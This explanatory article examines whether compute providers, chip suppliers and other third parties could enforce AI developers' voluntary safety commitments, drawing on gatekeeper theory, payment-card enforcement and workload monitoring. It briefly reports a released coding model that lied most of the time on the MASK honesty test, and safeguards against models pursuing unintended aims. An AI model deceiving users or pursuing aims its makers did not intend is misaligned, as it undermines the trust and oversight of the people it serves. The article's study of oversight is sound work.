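# Third-party enforcement of voluntary AI safety commitments by compute providers, cloud platforms and chip suppliers

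## What AI developers have promised and why the promises lack an enforcer

Third-party enforcement of voluntary AI safety commitments means having a company or institution other than the state hold an AI developer to its safety promises. It is mostly a proposal so far. A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that no law required the developer to make. The promises that draw the most attention come from frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

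AI developers need compute, the processing power for training and running AI models, which engineers measure in operations or hours of chip time. Chip suppliers such as Nvidia and TSMC design and make the hardware, and compute providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent it out from their data centres. Developers also need capital and, if they want to sell shares to the public, a stock exchange that will list them. A gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent or punish misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. Whether a cloud company or chip supplier could be a gatekeeper for AI safety depends partly on its own position and partly on whether the developers' promises are specific enough to enforce.

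### Four sets of promises

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to "red-team" their models, or deliberately attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other commitments covered watermarks for AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments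 until regulation on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. Nvidia and three other companies joined later. The central promise was that each company would write and maintain a policy that set risk thresholds, and would follow that policy when a model crossed one.

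A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes the tests and safeguards it will apply at each level of model capability. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google the Frontier Safety Framework. The developer describes a dangerous capability in advance, tests each new model for it, and applies a stated safeguard if the test finds it. Frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish one and follow it. But the developer still decides what goes into it, and SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compares that sum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Gallagher is a critic of the whole arrangement and writes for the Midas Project, a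 watchdog group that tracks these policies.

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use that day in place of "artificial intelligence".) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists who signed for each company: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. They agreed to four layers of controls:

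1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. An external auditor or evaluator, independent of the company, makes its own assessment of the controls.
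4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company deals with what they find.

Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest compute providers, did not sign the Accord, although Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch where the others signed it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*; Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Stan, citing Semafor and Politico, reports that Zuckerberg circulated the draft and that Huang, who heads the leading chip supplier, gathered support for it among the guests.

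Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification process, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. Business Standard noted that the companies also have no common auditor or testing method, though they agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, at a time when plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow their development.

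The wording of the accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has a subtler weakness. The auditor is to assess whether controls "are operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended, since the text contains no outside standard. An auditor could therefore pass a weak control that works as designed. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the clause doesn't mention any recipient outside the company.

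On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, and the White House announced dates. (The White House list had SpaceX where the Accord had xAI; Musk runs both.) According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make the Accord easier to check than anything in the 2023 commitments, since it will be clear whether a company has hired an auditor on time. The deadline for hiring the auditor is a month before the deadline for the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably apply. The White House announced no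 consequence for missing a date.

In June 2026, Trump ordered a second voluntary federal scheme, under which officials examine frontier models before release. It is even less useful to outsiders such as cloud companies, because they cannot hold customers to rules they have not seen. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public did not know which models the scheme covered, where its thresholds lay or which "trusted partners" got early access to the models.

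Congress may yet make some of these promises legally binding. According to Crowell & Moring, a bill called the FRONTIER Act contains many of the Accord's principles, including independent third-party evaluation. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the bill's Democratic author was still reworking the text and that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

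### How far companies have kept their word

Wang and colleagues, who studied the 2023 White House commitments, made the most careful attempt to measure compliance. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the original text, such as "internal red-teaming" and "insider threat detection program". They then scored 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 judgements in all. A company got a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

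The mean score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where most scored zero. The paper has two averages for that commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, because Palantir is among the zeros in the text but has all three points in the table.

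The 53% figure is the share of indicators for which a company had published proof, not the share of promises that companies kept. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company might guard its weights very well, say nothing about it for good security reasons, and score zero for weight security. Other features of the method push scores up. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. A company also kept its point for a commitment even when some of its other actions worked against that commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children for its partnerships with child-protection groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there.

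The scores show that an outsider with patience and a good method could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, more than a year after most of them had made their commitments. Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the drafting. Nobody had defined what would count as "empowering trust and safety teams" or "protecting children", so the researchers had to invent a test for each. Any third party that wanted to enforce these commitments would have to do the same, and a company facing a penalty would dispute the test.

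The scores also stop 21 months before the Accord. More recent scoring assesses the content of safety frameworks rather than the companies' conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It concludes that the commitments are often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them.

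Gallagher describes two cases that show this. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards for that class against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. The dispute was left unresolved because there is no independent body that could rule on it before a model ships.

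xAI had given a number, which ought to be harder to argue with. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. So precise drafting helps with the measurement, but somebody still has to decide which models a rule covers, and at present the developer decides.

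### When the developer rewrites the promise

A developer can also change the text of its commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was, in Gallagher's judgement, the strongest safety commitment that any frontier developer had made. It required Anthropic to put a specified safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a specified capability. In February 2026 the company published version 3.0, which dropped the core commitment to pause development when it cannot meet its safety thresholds.

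Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that finding a model had crossed a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown, which created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Even if both explanations are sincere, they imply that the promise held only as long as Anthropic could keep it without serious commercial harm.

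Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the pledge to pause, leaving outsiders with less to hold the company to. If a cloud company had learned in January 2026, before the change, that Anthropic was training a model whose safeguards fell short of the policy, it could have pointed to a broken promise. Once version 3.0 appeared, the same conduct no longer broke that pledge. The Seoul commitments don't prevent such a change, since a company that promises to maintain and follow a framework remains free to amend it. SB 53 adds little. For that law Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the scaling policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic fully compliant with this framework because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

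Outsiders still have some ways to hold a developer to account after it changes a policy. The old text is public and dated, so anyone can judge past conduct by the version then in force. A false statement about current practice may itself create legal liability, at least for a company that sells shares. A business partner could also copy a particular version of a policy into a contract, so that later edits would not change what the developer owes. Only firms that the developer has to sign contracts with can do this, which is one reason to be interested in its suppliers.

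Of Anthropic's two explanations, Kaplan's supports enforcement by suppliers. If a strict promise burdens one company and spares its rivals, a compute provider that set the same condition for every frontier customer would remove much of the reason for dropping the promise. Karnofsky's explanation points to a risk. The developer runs the tests that decide whether a threshold has been crossed, and a heavier penalty for crossing it gives the developer more reason to find that it hasn't been. Enforcement that relies on a developer's own test results could therefore make those results less reliable.

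One can accept the case for letting developers write their own safety commitments and still want somebody else to check them. Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and use one approach across many jurisdictions. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites as an opponent of her view, thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and considers it a possible strength of SB 53 that it prescribes so little.

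### A precedent in the chemical industry

Other industries made similar promises long before AI, and researchers have studied the results. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry's trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care. Member firms pledged to follow codes of practice on health, safety and the environment. In its early years the programme had no outside verification and, in practice, no sanctions for members who didn't follow the codes.

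Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used these reports to compare chemical firms inside and outside the programme from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. They found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. Firms that were dirtier than their peers had also been more likely to join. King and Lenox argue that a code without sanctions attracts firms that want a good reputation and can get it without doing the work to improve.

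The study is observational, and firms that joined may have differed from other firms in ways the data do not capture. The parallel with AI is also imperfect. The companies that signed the White House commitments first scored 69.0% on average, against 44.6% for those that signed later. This gives no sign that the worst performers rushed to join, although a score for published evidence is very different from a measurement of pollution. The register is the most instructive part of the chemical case. King and Lenox could show that the programme was failing because a law required members and non-members to disclose the same numbers every year, whereas Wang and colleagues had only what companies chose to publish.

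### Who supplies a frontier developer

A frontier developer relies on several other companies to build a model and often to sell it. A chip designer, most often Nvidia, designs the processor, and a chip maker manufactures it. For the most advanced designs, the manufacturer is usually TSMC in Taiwan. A data centre owner provides the building, power and cooling needed to run thousands of these chips together. A cloud company rents out the chips by the hour, often in its own data centres and sometimes in leased space. When the model is finished, the developer may sell it directly or through a model platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service that offers models from several developers.

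The roles overlap considerably. Google designs chips, owns data centres, runs a cloud and trains frontier models on its own hardware, so for much of this chain it would have to enforce its commitments against itself. Meta and xAI also run large data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied much more on other companies' compute, and compute providers have the most leverage over companies in their position.

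Several of the suppliers have made safety promises themselves. The table shows which of them signed what, with their scores from Wang and colleagues.

| Company | Main role as supplier | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud, model platform | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | 66.7% |
| Microsoft | Cloud, model platform | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | 73.3% |
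| Google | Cloud, model platform, chip design | Signed | Signed | Signed | 76.7% |
| Nvidia | Chip design | Signed | Joined later | Signed | 50.0% |

TSMC signed none of the three. The suppliers that did sign were making promises about their own conduct, so their signatures are little evidence that they would enforce anyone else's. The Accord describes every company as responsible for "developing its own technology safely", and Nvidia and Google are not asked in any of its four layers to look into what a customer does with their chips. Wang and colleagues criticised the 2023 commitments for giving the same list to companies in different parts of the supply chain, and recommended that future commitments be written for particular parts of it. Neither their recommendation nor the Accord includes a duty for suppliers to police the developers they serve.

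Suppliers may also push developers to abandon their commitments. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted, in a passage that Gallagher quotes, that developers would discard scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". They expected the pressure to come from the investors and compute providers who fund billion-dollar training runs and would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns.

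## What a third party needs in order to enforce a promise

Accountants, lawyers and banks have long earned fees from clients whose misconduct they could stop by refusing to help. An auditor who won't sign false accounts, for example, can keep a company from using them to sell shares. Cloud companies are now in the same position with AI developers. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) is the classic account of when the law should hold such private parties liable for failing to refuse.

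### Kraakman's conditions

Gatekeepers matter most when direct punishment fails. A fine does little to deter a wrongdoer who expects to escape notice or couldn't pay it. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), a survey of research on when one party should answer for another's wrongs, Kraakman notes that people who can't pay for the damage they might do have too little reason to take care. An AI developer is in the same position if its model could do more damage than the company is worth.

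Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists four conditions that Kraakman set for making someone a gatekeeper by law:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
2. Private parties have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers are on the market.
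4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered how enforcement can harm innocent parties. A cloud company that inspected every customer's work to catch one careless developer would burden thousands of customers who had promised nothing.

The second condition is reversed for voluntary AI commitments. Kraakman asked when the law should impose a duty, and none is needed where third parties would act anyway. But no law obliges a cloud company to enforce its customers' safety promises, so the company's own incentives have to be strong enough. Weak incentives are an argument for legislation. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose legally requiring compute providers to keep records, verify what customers do and in some cases cut them off. They point out that aviation rules already make airlines check passengers'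 identities and refuse boarding in specified cases.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that a legal duty on third parties is justified only if adding it to the wrongdoers' own liability deters misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives would. That depends on many conditions that policymakers can't easily establish.

Zittrain summarises three roles that Kraakman distinguished for a third party. A whistleblower reports suspected misconduct to the authorities. A bouncer turns away anyone who fails a simple test, and a chaperone uses a close, continuing relationship to watch a client and influence its conduct. Most promises in a safety framework need a chaperone, because no simple test can show whether, for example, a safeguard against biological misuse is adequate. A few are simple enough for a bouncer, such as the White House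 Accord's promise to hire an external auditor, which a supplier could check with one email.

### Whom the gatekeeper works for

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship among three parties: a regulator that makes a rule, a target that must follow it, and an intermediary that helps put it into effect. The regulator can be private. Fairtrade International, for example, writes standards for farm products, and a separate organisation, FLOCERT, inspects the producers. An intermediary is useful because it has something the regulator lacks, such as access to the target, technical expertise, independence, or legitimacy in the eyes of the people affected.

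A safety framework fits this scheme badly because the developer is both regulator and target. A cloud company that tried to enforce one would have no separate regulator to settle what the rules mean or to support it in a dispute with the developer. It would also have to do much of the interpreting itself, and Abbott and his co-authors observe that intermediaries who interpret and adapt loose rules can become secondary regulators, whether they mean to or not. If Microsoft had to decide what "adequate safeguards" meant for a customer whose models compete with its own, the customer could fairly object that nobody had authorized Microsoft to make that decision.

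Intermediaries can also come under the control of the companies they check. The risk is greatest when a company pays for its own inspection and can switch inspectors. Abbott and colleagues cite a Karachi factory that burned down in 2012 after accredited private auditors had recently certified it. They add that inspection firms tend to prefer checking documents, which is cheaper than visiting sites, and push for rules that suit document checks.

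The Accord's external auditor will be open to this kind of pressure because the company it assesses will hire it. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), a study of outside experts who advise companies on obeying the law, proposes a remedy. Public enforcers often treat a corporate wrongdoer leniently if it relied on such experts, and the study would make that leniency depend on the experts facing a real threat of liability, or at least on transparency about their work.

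### When a developer keeps its promise

A small model helps to separate the things that enforcement requires. Suppose that keeping a promise costs a developer C, in delay, extra staff or lost sales. If the developer breaks the promise, there is a chance d that a gatekeeper detects the breach, a chance s that the gatekeeper then acts, and a loss L if it does. A developer that cares only about money keeps the promise if

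d × s × L ≥ C

Detection here means both seeing the conduct and recognising it as a breach. If a gatekeeper has a 70% chance of seeing a breach and a 70% chance of recognising one it has seen, its probability of detection, d, is about 0.5.

For a hypothetical developer, let C be $2 billion, d be 0.5 and L be $10 billion. The expected loss from a breach is then $5 billion × s, so s must be at least 0.4 for the loss to match the $2 billion saved. If the developer puts the chance of action at only 0.3, it expects to save $2 billion by breaking its promise and lose $1.5 billion.

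L shrinks when the developer can go elsewhere. Suppose that losing its compute provider costs the developer $0.9 billion for every month without a replacement, plus $1 billion to move its work. If finding a replacement takes ten months, L is the $10 billion of the example. If a rival can step in after three months, L is only $3.7 billion, and s would have to be at least 1.08. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even a provider certain to act could not deter the breach. With these numbers, the threat can work only if the developer would be without a replacement for at least 3.3 months. This is why Kraakman's third condition mentions the wrongdoer's market alternatives, and why a refusal that all providers honour is a much stronger deterrent than a refusal by one.

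Punishing developers by mistake also weakens the threat. If a developer that keeps its promise still has a chance f of being punished, it gains less by keeping it, and the condition becomes (d × s − f) × L ≥ C. With f at 0.1 and the other figures as before, the required s rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Vague promises weaken the threat both by making real breaches harder to recognise and by making false accusations more likely.

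The model treats d, s and L as independent, but in practice they affect each other. A harsher penalty gives the developer more reason to hide a breach, which lowers d, and the gatekeeper usually loses more by imposing it, which lowers s. A milder penalty can therefore deter more. In the example, a $6 billion loss that the gatekeeper has an 80% chance of imposing deters the breach, because the expected loss is $2.4 billion after accounting for the chance of detection. A $10 billion loss with a 30% chance of being imposed does not. The model also leaves out any desire the developer has to be safe for its own sake, which would make all these thresholds easier to meet.

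### When a gatekeeper acts

The gatekeeper has a calculation of its own. It acts if

A + R + O > B

where A is the legal liability it expects to avoid by acting, R the harm to its reputation that it avoids, O any other loss it avoids, and B the business it gives up.

In another example with invented numbers, a compute provider stands to earn $3 billion in profit from the rest of a developer's contract. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the breach will lead to an accident for which a court makes it pay $5 billion, so A is $0.5 billion. It values the protection of its reputation at $0.3 billion and expects no other benefit. By acting, it would give up $3 billion to avoid losses of $0.8 billion, so it does nothing.

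B depends on what else the provider could do with the chips. If other customers are waiting for them and would pay nearly as much, cutting off the developer might cost the provider only $0.4 billion, and it would act. The same shortage would make it harder for the developer to find a replacement. Both conditions are therefore easier to meet when compute is scarce than when there is a glut.

A developer can work this out as well as the provider can, and its estimate of the result determines s. If B is obviously much larger than the other side, the developer can treat s as close to zero, even if their contract allows termination. Kraakman's 1998 survey describes a similar problem inside companies. A firm that is liable for its employees' wrongs may threaten to investigate them, but once a wrong has occurred, an investigation brings the firm only expense and more legal exposure. Employees can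 see this and may not believe the threat. Kraakman mentions two solutions. The firm may have a reputation for following through, or the law may make it liable only if it failed to take reasonable steps, so that investigating protects it.

The gatekeeper may also prefer not to find out about violations. Kraakman's survey cites the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, who showed in 1994 that a firm may monitor too little, or not at all, when what it learns could be used to hold it liable. Zittrain describes two early internet cases that gave companies the same incentive. In 1991 a court cleared the online service CompuServe over a defamatory newsletter because it had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, which carries heavier responsibility, partly because Prodigy screened its users' messages. Congress overrode the Prodigy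 decision a year later, but only for that kind of service. A cloud company that reviews its customers' safety tests might reasonably worry that a court would hold it responsible for what it missed.

One answer is to pay gatekeepers for doing the job well. Cunningham's *Beyond Liability* argues that the threat of liability failed to make many financial gatekeepers effective and discourages them from taking on tasks such as looking for fraud. A reward adds to the left-hand side of the gatekeeper's condition without discouraging such work. But paying a gatekeeper for each breach it finds would give it a reason to find breaches that hadn't happened, which would raise f. Someone else would have to confirm each finding before the gatekeeper was paid.

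### Ten candidates

The table applies these considerations to ten kinds of third party. The entries are rough judgements about a typical case.

| Third party | What it sees | What it can withhold | How easily a developer replaces it | What it gains by acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Orders, and little of what happens after the sale | Future chips and support | With difficulty | Goodwill from governments, at the price of sales |
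| Chip maker | Designs and order volumes | Manufacturing capacity | Hardly at all for the most advanced chips | Very little, since its customer is usually the designer |
| Compute provider | Billing and hardware use, but not normally code or data | Computing power | In months, if others have capacity to spare | Less risk of blame or liability, at the price of a large customer |
| Model platform | The finished model's behaviour and published test results | One sales channel | Easily, if the developer also sells directly | Protection for its own business customers |
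| App store | The app, but not the model's training | Access to phone users | With difficulty on phones, though the web remains open | Trust in the store, at the price of commissions |
| Insurer | What the developer reveals when it applies, and later claims | Cover, or an affordable premium | By finding another insurer or going without | Fewer claims to pay |
| Auditor | Internal controls, as far as the developer gives access | A favourable report | Easily, since the developer hires it | Its reputation, at the price of fees |
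| Stock exchange | Public filings | A listing | With difficulty, but only companies that want a listing need one | Trust in its market, at the price of fees |
| Investor | Accounts and, for large holders, board papers | New money and votes | Easily when capital is plentiful | A safer investment, unless the breach is profitable |
| Media | Leaks, documents and public tests | Nothing, but they can publish | Not at all, since there is no contract to end | Readers and reputation |

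None of the ten does well in every column. Chip makers are nearly impossible to replace but are far removed from the conduct being promised. An auditor may see more than anyone else outside the developer, but the developer can hire a more lenient one next year. An insurer perhaps has the most natural motive to enforce a promise, because a careless client costs it money directly, but it has no leverage over a developer that can do without insurance.

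News organisations cause losses by informing people who can act. They are not strictly gatekeepers, because they have nothing to withhold. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) gives the example of Project Maven, a US military project to classify drone footage. Google withdrew from it in 2018 after press coverage and protests by its employees. In terms of the model, a newspaper mostly raises d and relies on employees, customers or investors to supply L.

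Enforcement can therefore be split between organisations. One could observe, another could judge the evidence, and a third could hold the contract that makes the penalty effective. The payment-card industry has divided the work this way for about two decades.

### How card networks enforce a security standard

A shop that accepts cards handles data that thieves can use to commit fraud. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets rules for protecting this data, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks. Private contracts enforce the standard, which is not itself a law, in the following steps.

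1. **One standard.** American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa agreed on common rules in 2004, and in 2006 they set up a council to maintain them. The council writes the standard and trains assessors, but it leaves penalties to the card networks.
2. **Rules for banks.** A shop that takes Visa or Mastercard normally has its contract with a bank, called the acquirer, which processes its card payments. The network's rules make the acquirer responsible for its merchants' compliance.
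3. **Merchant contracts.** The acquirer passes the duty on. The merchant agrees to follow the standard, to prove that it does, and to reimburse the bank for any charge that the network imposes because of it.
4. **Proof.** The largest merchants, which for Visa and Mastercard means those with more than six million of the network's transactions a year, need a full assessment every year by an outside assessor or a trained internal one. Most smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire.
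5. **Detection.** When stolen card details turn up in fraud, the banks that issued the cards look for a shop where customers had used all of them. The network can then make that shop hire an approved forensic investigator.
6. **Penalties.** The network charges the acquirer, and the acquirer collects from the merchant. It can also stop processing the merchant's payments.

Mastercard also maintains a database of merchants that acquirers have dropped. The recorded reasons include failure to meet the security standard. Acquirers have to check the database before they sign up a new merchant, so a merchant that loses one bank may have trouble finding another, which keeps L high. Mann, in *The Promise of Internet Intermediary Liability*, calls this kind of arrangement a "hot list" and argues that payment companies are particularly effective gatekeepers because there are so few of them that wrongdoers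 struggle to find a replacement.

The networks make this effort because fraud threatens their business. They earn fees when people use cards, and people use cards less if they fear fraud. Much of the direct loss falls on the issuing banks, since US law limits what a credit-card holder owes for unauthorised use to $50, and the banks must also replace the stolen cards. When the standard first appeared, Visa and Mastercard still belonged to their member banks, so the banks harmed by careless merchants owned the networks that could discipline those merchants. Merchants pay for their own assessments and security, so the networks avoid most of the expense. Except for the largest retailers, losing one merchant hardly affects a network's revenue. Mann similarly concluded that market incentives already seemed to be driving intermediaries to make substantial efforts on online security in general, so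 new legal liability would probably add little.

In 2008 intruders stole data on more than 100 million cards from Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor that had passed its security assessment that year. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies only after the theft became public. A passed assessment was therefore poor evidence of security, and the network detected problems most reliably after the harm was done. Penalties are also disputed. After a data theft at the shoe retailer Genesco, Visa charged the retailer's two banks about $13 million, which they collected from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that it had complied with the standard and that the charges were unlawful penalties.

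AI suppliers could copy the card industry's contracts fairly easily, but the other conditions are harder to reproduce. Card theft produces fraud reports that lead back to a particular shop, whereas a developer can skip a promised safety test without leaving any trace outside the company. A careless shop costs the card industry money, but most of the harm from an unsafe model might fall on people who have no contract with the cloud company. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, dropping one could also cost a provider far more than losing a shop costs a card network. A shared blacklist would stop a developer from moving to another provider, but an agreement among rival cloud companies to refuse the same customer could bring an antitrust case.

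## What a compute provider can observe about a developer's work

A compute provider knows how many chips a developer is using and how hard they are running, but it usually can't see the developer's code or data. It can therefore detect some broken promises more easily than others. If a developer keeps training after pledging to stop, the provider will see thousands of busy chips in its usage data, but it may see nothing unusual if the developer skips a promised test of a model for dangerous knowledge.

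Heim and colleagues divide the duties that they propose for compute providers into four roles:

- As a securer, the provider protects the developer's model weights, algorithms and data from theft.
- As a record keeper, it stores information about who used which machines and when, so that investigators can trace a model after an accident.
- As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether the customer's work matches what it has declared.
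- As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws computing power when a customer breaks the rules.

Providers already guard their buildings and keep records as part of normal business, and they are technically able to cut off any account. Checking what a customer is doing is harder, and much of Heim and colleagues' technical analysis deals with it. They distinguish this checking from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer because of a tip from the police, or it might pass its own findings to a regulator and let the regulator decide what to do.

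### What the records contain

Heim and colleagues worked out what providers record by reading published privacy policies and conducting six interviews with large and small providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarizes their findings. A cluster is a group of linked computers that work on the same task.

| Type of data | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
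|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, network traffic between computers | Yes | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Single computer | How busy each chip is, traffic to and from its memory | Some providers do | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
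| Content | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | The provider normally has nothing to check |

Billing data is the hardest to falsify because a customer who wants 50,000 chips for three months has to order and pay for them. A customer can disguise a job by changing its patterns of power use and network traffic, but the job then usually takes longer and costs more. Heim and colleagues think the extra time and expense might be large enough to make many kinds of disguise unattractive on a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

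### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means inferring from usage data whether a customer is training a model, running one or doing something else. Developers typically try out designs, train the chosen one on a very large dataset, refine the result on smaller datasets, and then deploy the model to answer users' requests. Running a trained model is called inference.

In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to stand out from other work in several ways. It would occupy tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them. The chips would work at a fairly constant rate and pass data to one another in regular patterns. They would exchange little data with the internet, whereas a model that serves the public takes in requests and sends out answers all day.

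The paper suggests how a provider could use these differences:

1. The provider lists the combinations of chips and networks on which a customer could train a frontier model at reasonable cost. This list may be short.
2. It collects data on known jobs, real or simulated, for each combination.
3. From these data it derives rules for recognising each type of job, or trains a machine-learning classifier to do so, and tests the result.
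4. When a customer asks for one of the listed combinations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the machines are for.
5. It compares the answer with what the classifier finds, and investigates further if the classifier is unsure.

Some research suggests that compute providers could identify the kind of work a customer is running. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT, which could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Other researchers got similar results for scientific computing, some of them from power use alone. But most of these researchers ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, so the data were tidier than a commercial cloud's would be, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake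 means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A private enforcer would have the same problem, since false accusations weaken its threat of enforcement.

Training has also changed since 2024. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the attempts is inference, even though it is done for training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* treats this kind of inference as having quite different policy consequences from inference for customers. A provider would probably find the two harder to tell apart than Heim and colleagues' description of a training run suggests, although the amount of external network traffic should still help. Heim and colleagues warned that the signs would shift as algorithms changed and that providers would have to keep updating their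 methods.

### Counting operations

Compute accounting is an estimate of how much computation a customer has done. The simplest version needs only billing data and an assumption about utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a real job achieves:

operations = number of chips × top speed per chip × utilisation × seconds of use

Suppose that a developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, and utilisation is 40%. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

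100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

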